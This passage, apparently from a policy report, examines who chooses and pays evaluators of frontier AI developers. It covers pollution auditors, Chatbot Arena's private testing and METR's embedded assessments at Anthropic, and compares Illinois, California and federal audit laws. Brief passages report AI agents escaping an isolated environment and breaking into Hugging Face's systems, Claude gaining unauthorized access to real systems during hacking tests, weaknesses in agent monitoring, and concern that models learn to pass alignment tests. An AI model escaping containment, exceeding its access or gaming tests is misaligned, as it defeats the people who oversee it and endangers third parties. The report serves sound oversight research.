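| A fee above the market price | Year 1 | None |
| Surprise repeat measurements | Year 1 | Tentative |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Year 2 | Suggestive |

Accuracy pay began later than the rest of the new system, which helps separate its effect. During the first year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system fell, probably because the factories were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began, the reported levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. This suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made them more honest, provided nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

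The evidence on repeat measurements comes from plants under the old system, where auditors reported more accurately if the engineers had recently visited one of their plants. The auditors may have realized that the engineers could visit any plant.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform worked only in combination. If factories could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business, even with some rechecking. If nobody rechecked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The Gujarat results therefore don't show that a pooled fund or random assignment would work alone.

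The remedy also depended on being able to recheck the auditors' readings. A second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the results. Even then, Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might start to collude with the auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the safety of securities, including bundles of mortgages. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages got top ratings and then collapsed with the housing market. The collapse alone doesn't show that the fees were to blame, because an agency could have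 misjudged the market honestly. Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront, but Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform, in this or any other market, that had fundamentally changed the auditor's incentives.

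### Two gold medals, two sets of graders

AI developers can also choose who grades them. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Olympiad's official coordinators, who also grade the students, graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medalists to grade its own.

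Former medalists know what a good proof looks like, but the coordinators also have an official marking scheme that sets out how many points to deduct for each kind of gap. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that outsiders did not have this scheme, and that losing one point would have turned gold into silver. Luong worked for a rival, but the objection is fair. When a medal depends on one point, the developer should not choose who decides whether to deduct it.

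The harm here is only suspected. OpenAI published its proofs so any mathematician could check them, which made up for much of the weakness in the grading.

The official grading had limits too. The coordinators could confirm that Google DeepMind's finished proofs were correct, but they couldn't tell how much computing power the company had used or whether a person had helped. To check that, they would have had to run the system themselves.

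### FrontierMath and its sponsor

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. The research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 but disclosed the funding only that December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

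Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. But a developer that has the answers can benefit without training on them, either by seeing which kinds of problem its model gets wrong and working on those, or by testing several versions of the model and announcing only the best result. CASP has reportedly taken money from a competitor too, but its competitors do not get the answers in advance.

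There is no proof that OpenAI misused its access. The public version of o3 got a suspiciously low score of about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but it was not the model OpenAI had tested the previous December. OpenAI may also have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

The late disclosure damaged trust, because people had read the December score without knowing that the company being tested had paid for the test. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement. It also planned to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. A much worse result on those problems than on the rest would be a warning sign.

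### Private tests on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, became the best-known public ranking of AI chatbots. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two ratings determines the chance that one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model leading by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the time, and one leading by 10 points about 51 percent.

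The visitors are independent judges, and they vote without seeing the models' names. But in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model at the same time, and that the site published only the score of the version they chose to release. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

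Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200, and each copy's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1,215. With 27 copies, the best will score about 1,220.

How much this matters depends on how widely the scores vary, which Singh and colleagues do not settle. In their simulations, they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, the organization that runs the ranking, replied that the critics had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

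Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model on the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That's true, but a developer who can pick the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and a developer who releases a better version deserves the higher score. Arena argues that a good test should help developers find their best model. But if the other scores stay secret, the public can't tell whether the released version is better or scored higher by chance. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped over this point.

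Private tests also bring developers more of the visitors' questions, which they can use to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. When the researchers trained a model on a mix containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, was 49.9 percent, compared with 23.5 percent when the mix contained none. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about a ranking based on human votes.

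Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and they began to investigate after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena, which was defending its own rules, denied favoring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, at least twice as many as companies like OpenAI or xAI.

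Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's preliminary plans were more modest. It would state explicitly that all developers could test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. CASP also lets some laboratories enter several groups, but it normally publishes all their results.

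### First Proof adds graders

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, started with no official graders and added them in its second round. In February 2026, the mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Anyone could spend a week trying to solve them with AI. The test was blind, but the organizers did not grade the solutions or check how much a person had helped the AI. Participants discussed among themselves which proofs were right.

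The organizers treated this as an experiment and tightened the rules for the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran every test themselves and gave each system 24 hours to solve ten problems without further human input. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams built using publicly available models.

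The mathematicians who contributed problems also faced two restrictions meant to keep the problems away from AI companies. They could discuss the problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no data, and they had to promise not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026.

Thirty mathematicians served as referees, with two or three grading each solution. The organizers replaced the names of the AI systems with animal names. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted an error as minor if they would trust another expert to fix it without checking the correction. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, but no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

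The referees' reports show why expert graders matter. The AI systems often worked through the routine parts of a proof in great detail and then skipped the hardest step. Some of the systems cited papers that did not contain the results they needed. A grader who was rushed or hoped the system would pass could easily have missed these flaws.

Abouzaid and colleagues planned an informal public round without official grading for June and July 2026, and a third formal round for August to October with a process similar to the second.

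The roles in the second round still overlapped in places. The editors, who gave the final verdict on each solution, knew which AI system had produced it. They based their verdicts on the referees' reports and published both, so readers can check whether an editor was kinder to a system than the referees were.

First Proof also asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering testing. It accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and was waiting for money from Google.org. The money helps pay for creating the problems and grading the solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but the editors get none of it. Because the names were hidden, a referee could hardly have favored OpenAI over the academic teams, but could still have been too generous to AI systems in general, which would suit all the donors.

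## How outside evaluators of frontier AI developers are chosen, given access and allowed to publish

Outside evaluators of frontier AI developers rarely have as much control over their tests and publication as First Proof's organizers had. They often want to test a model before its release or see how a company uses its models internally, and both require the company's permission. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers therefore largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public.

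The table applies the six questions about CASP to frontier AI in late 2026.

| Question | Usual answer for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Who picks the questions? | The evaluator designs its own tests, within a scope the developer accepts |
| Who holds the answers? | The evaluator, for its own test tasks; the developer, for evidence about what happens inside the company |
| Who competes? | Usually one developer at a time |
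| Who judges? | The developer, then an evaluator it has let in |
| Who publishes? | Both, but the developer can often edit or redact the evaluator's text |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers for government institutes, donors for METR, the developer for work it commissions |

A CASP competitor who distrusts an assessor can only stay out of the round. An AI developer can invite a different evaluator.

### Tests before release

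Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets their software send a model questions and receive its answers (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it had API access for 10 business days and could read the model's reasoning. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as a supplement.

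Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a summary of its test of Claude Opus 5.5, again after 10 business days of access. METR gave the model five tasks to test whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so. METR warned that it had not checked whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model was aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developer intended. Someone who knows only that METR tested the model could easily assume it had checked both.

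METR did both tests under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary of each test for the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic could edit the drafts, and METR approved the final text. METR could have refused to approve a misleading version, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed.

Government institutes also test models before release. In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they don't need fees from developers, but they still need developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. The 2024 announcement did not settle who could edit or hold back the results.

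Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) refers to an embarrassing incident that the UK institute publicly reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, it is standard to test a model's hacking ability without the cyber safeguards in the version customers use.

### Reading the developer's private files

Evaluators need internal documents to judge how well a company supervises the AI agents that work for its own staff, because a test through an API cannot show this. METR has reviewed several of the published risk reports in which Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

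Two months later METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, judging that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the danger of AI systems automating research. METR (2026) published this review together with an updated one, reached after Anthropic responded, that took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It promised a third review if the revised report contained anything that changed METR's opinion.

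METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period, in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of the terms. The companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning those models wrote before answering, and see non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

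### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

One METR employee did the first such assessment of a frontier AI developer in March 2026, spending three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. According to 4o4-ai.pages.dev, Anthropic gave substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available throughout. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but some METR staff received a redacted version, so some of the employee's own colleagues could not check everything. METR said publicly that the exercise had found several new vulnerabilities, that Anthropic had fixed some of them, and that none severely undermined the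 main claims in the risk report on Opus 4.6.

The second assessment followed an incident during internal testing in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to read, and left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR published the results under a title that begins "Brief independent investigation".

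Two chief executives then promised outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give a team of them ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised employee-like access too, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Kalkar and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to mounting public and political pressure.

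Within weeks, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) said in the headline of *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the risk analysis. Abdullahi (2026) reported the same level of access in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, but noted that it raised questions about independent oversight and transparency.

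### METR's review of the August risk report

Five days after that announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under older and weaker terms. The risk report, from August 2026, covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The reviewers based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their work relatively lightweight.

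METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That limit disappears as models improve, so METR would have to repeat the assessment for each stronger model.

The reviewers were much more critical of the report itself. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that risk is low. These judgments are compatible, because a reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion and still find its methods inadequate.

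Anthropic's internal report also contained examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of a weakness in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But without the examples, the public has to trust METR about how much weaker the monitoring is. In CASP, by contrast, when an assessor calls a predicted structure poor, anyone can look up the experimental structure and check.

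Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and says none of its conclusions changed. The review is good evidence that Anthropic will allow harsh criticism to be published, at least when the overall verdict is favorable.

Even a rarely used veto can mislead the public. Suppose outside evaluators write ten reviews, four of them unfavorable, and developers veto two of those four. Of the eight reviews the public sees, 25 percent are unfavorable, compared with 40 percent of all ten. The public can correct for the missing reviews only if evaluators are at least allowed to announce that a veto took place.

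### More access, more redaction

METR used the new access for its next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is plausible, since Anthropic's research methods are very valuable to its rivals, but the same reason could be used to redact almost any detailed evidence about fast research.

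METR could say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers might have accepted METR's summary of clear evidence, but other experts would want to examine uncertain evidence themselves.

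A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives the conclusions METR reached with this access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the risk report and could compare it with the public one.

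*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

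Anthropic's public sentence was not false, and the company had some justification for saying the factor was under 2, because it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But most readers would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2, and they could not have learned that the estimate was closer than that without an outsider who had seen both versions.

News coverage also dropped some of the published verdict's qualifications. Most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. Most of the best evidence was redacted, so readers had little to check either statement against.

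The developer's rights over METR's text have varied a lot within a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do to the text | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Decide which non-public evidence to release | A report on four developers |
| Tests of two Claude models, September | Edit the summary, subject to METR's approval | The agreed summaries |
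| Review of the section on misalignment, October | Veto or redact it | The review, without redactions |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so | The conclusions, without most of the best evidence |

The review that could be vetoed lost nothing, while the one that could only be redacted was cut most heavily, probably because the embedded team had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Better access therefore does not automatically give the public better evidence, and a promise not to veto a report is worth less than it sounds if the developer can still remove the details.

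*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which came out before these redactions, explains why the detail matters. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing", and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards by arguing about it. An accountant can sign off on private books because other accountants would apply the same rules, but METR has no such rules, so its verdict depends more on its own judgment.

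Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would limit redaction. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any cut mattered to its conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. METR's November terms already include the disclosure of important redactions. Sensitive information is hard to separate from unfavorable findings, because a detailed account of a weakness is often both, and Charnock and colleagues let the developer make the first decision.

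### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has tried to settle the minimum terms in advance. Its AEF-1 standard, from 2025, asks whether a particular evaluation met certain conditions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least put open-ended questions to the model. Ideally, they can also examine its internal workings.
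- **Computing power.** They have enough to repeat tests and to explore.
- **Time.** They have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Independence.** They decide what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the results.
- **Disclosure.** They are open about their methods.

METR's September tests probably meet the minimum for access. They are weaker on time, since METR called the results preliminary after 10 business days, and on independence, since Anthropic could edit the presentation. METR's right to approve the final text makes up for some of this. The November assessment did far better on access, but METR had to leave out much of the evidence and so could not present its results as it wished. An evaluation can therefore be strong on one condition of AEF-1 and weak on another, which a single label such as "independently evaluated" would hide.

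AEF-1 also assumes that the evaluator has been able to start. Adan and colleagues start earlier, with who controls the things an evaluation needs, such as computing power, money and the model itself. They would call an evaluator independent only if it can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish freely, continue when the next model comes out, and look for faults without risking its access. They treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, because the donor cannot take it back at will, and free credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control. By this stricter test, no evaluator that needs a developer's invitation is fully independent, however good the terms of a single evaluation.

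The Forum has since endorsed embedded assessments and outlined some minimum conditions for them too.

### How much outsiders should see

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wants developers to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Outsiders can repeat or review a developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that this last role is less about evaluating the developer's claims. A biologist who helps a company design a test for dangerous knowledge is working for the company, so a safety document that counts this help as outside assessment would mislead readers.

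The Forum says that even a developer's own employees may carry out open-ended assessments, in which assessors choose their own methods, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that test the model and build its safeguards. These employees may know the system better than any outside assessor, but they still work for the company whose claims they are judging.

The Forum would give outsiders "only the minimum information necessary" and protect secrets such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Charnock and colleagues would instead give evaluators anything they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares it. The Forum's rule works well when everybody knows what the evaluator needs, but badly when the purpose is to find problems nobody has thought of, because an evaluator can't explain why a document is necessary without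 knowing what is in it.

In August 2026, preparing to share records with METR led Anthropic to find a case it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and had found three. While gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, before METR had to analyze anything.

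Developers' worry about secrets is still reasonable, and evaluators working on site will see some confidential material by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they take certain jobs. They also argue that on-site access can be safer than remote access, because the developer can keep its most sensitive systems behind physical controls.

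### Access that the developer can withdraw

Gyges (2026) bluntly criticizes these arrangements in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not one. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges finds the comparison badly wrong because a bank can't remove its government supervisor.

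Gyges supports the charge that METR is close to AI companies by quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. CASP tolerates similar ties, but its readers can check the assessments for themselves, which METR's readers mostly cannot do.

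METR's record is better than Gyges's "No" suggests. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, that another was far from adequate, and that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that merely wanted to please Anthropic would not have said these things. METR published the last two statements after Gyges wrote.

But in both autumn reviews METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has therefore not had to decide how to respond to embedded evaluators who think the risk is high and want to say so, perhaps just before an important release. If that happened, Anthropic could end their access or give it to a more lenient evaluator, and the main obstacle would be its public promise. That promise has some force because rivals and politicians would notice if Anthropic broke it. A developer would attract much less attention by narrowing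 the scope of the next visit.

Evaluators may also hold back even when nobody threatens them. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead the company to deny them access later. Nobody has measured this effect on evaluators of frontier AI. The auditors in Gujarat depended on the polluting factories for fees. METR depends on Anthropic for access instead, which is just as hard for an evaluator of unreleased models to replace.

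### Who can do the work

Finding a replacement would be hard for the developer too. The Frontier Model Forum says few organizations can do this work, and names METR and Apollo Research as examples of groups with their own methods. The number depends on the task, and there is no agreed count. Many universities and companies can test a released model through an API, but the assessments in March and in July and August 2026 that gave evaluators employee-like access to a frontier developer involved only METR and Redwood Research.

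The outside teams are also small. METR had one person inside Anthropic in March and six in October. Charnock and colleagues call for continuous assessment, which would imply that developers host teams all year. A team of six at each of six developers would take 36 people who understand frontier AI, can keep secrets and don't work for a developer. Such people are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators from several organizations will increasingly have to work as one team to cover all the subjects.

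METR is based in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research in London. Governments have spread the work a little further. Ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes have taken part in three published joint tests, but Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, the institute from Kenya, the network's only African member, built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis. There is no published evidence that it ran a model. An institute in this position can help write a test but may not be able to rerun it if it doubts the result.

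Large consulting firms could add staff much faster than nonprofits or small institutes. After the September promises, Anthropic partnered with Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They cite the partnership as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation, and warn that such payments can create conflicts of interest. They also warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators.

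A firm like Accenture would probably bring experience of audits and contracts, and if many developers hired it, losing one client would matter less. But it might also hope to sell those developers other services. Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture itself, whereas auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a reform that stopped factories from choosing or paying their auditors.

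## Laws and proposals that would take the choice of evaluator away from developers

No US state law passed so far would require a developer to accept an evaluator chosen by someone else. But legislators have begun to regulate who may evaluate AI developers, how often, and who may read the results.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits of large developers. California's SB 813 has the state approve evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but does not require anyone to hire one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has not become law, would license IVOs and require the largest developers to use them.

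| Question | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an evaluator? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, with reports on the largest at least every six months |
| Who decides which evaluators qualify? | A state agency | Nobody in advance, though the auditor must be competent | The Commerce Department, for IVOs |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
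| Who pays? | The developer may | The developer may | Presumably the developer, since the bill creates no fund |
| Who sees the findings? | The law does not require publication | The developer, then officials and the public, with redactions | For IVO reports, the developer and the government together, then the public, with redactions |

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

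Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed the framework. The Illinois law does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little could pass by doing what it promised.

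The Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer can still change auditors. If an audit costs $2 million a year, the developer can't cut the fee by $500,000 because the report was critical, but it can hire someone else the next year, and then the critical auditor loses the whole $2 million. A fixed term for every auditor would weaken this threat, because the auditor would expect to lose the client anyway, but Illinois did not set one.

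The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, so they might not be able to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

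### State approval without a duty to use it

Illinois largely leaves developers to judge whether an auditor is competent, but California will set its own requirements under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an evaluator must show to become an independent verification organization (IVO) and how it can lose that status. The company being assessed may pay the IVO, provided the fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result. An IVO must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but it need not publish its findings about any company.

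Developers may want an audit anyway, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system. This also gives them a reason to look for an audit that is easy to pass.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must register by 2029.

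Connecticut is trying a smaller experiment. Under HB 5222, passed in May 2026, the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies can choose whether to take part, and passing can help them in civil lawsuits. Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also sets out situations in which developers need independent assessments (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). But as the Illinois law shows, requiring an independent assessment does not settle who chooses the assessor.

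### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 23 July 2026, when Obernolte introduced it and the House referred it to two committees. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

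The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do.

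To get a license, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would lose the license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give an IVO a reason to be strict, but only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes. The under secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, but the bill does not require regular checks like the random repeat measurements in Gujarat.

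The FRONTIER Act counts safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests alone cannot settle that judgment, because two competent evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much medical progress would justify a small chance of disaster. A developer free to choose among licensed IVOs could choose one that shares its view of that tradeoff.

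The reporting rules are stronger. The IVO would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government would not have to rely on the developer for it. The developer would then publish a redacted version within 30 days. If the attorney general thought the developer had redacted too much, the under secretary could read the full report and rule on the redactions. No outside official had that role when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment in November. However, the public could not get the full report through a freedom of information request.

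The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill and likes that it draws on private specialists' expertise and incentive to compete. Competition could make evaluators more skilled, but it could also make them more lenient, as it may have done when banks shopped for credit ratings. The bill seems to have been written with this danger in mind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a yearly report to Congress on the IVO market and the IVOs' independence from the industry.

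The same summary lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill aims to override. If Congress passed the bill, the federal system could replace the Illinois audits, and developers would still choose their evaluators. Even so, some in the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing rules in an earlier federal draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

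### A fund that hires the evaluators

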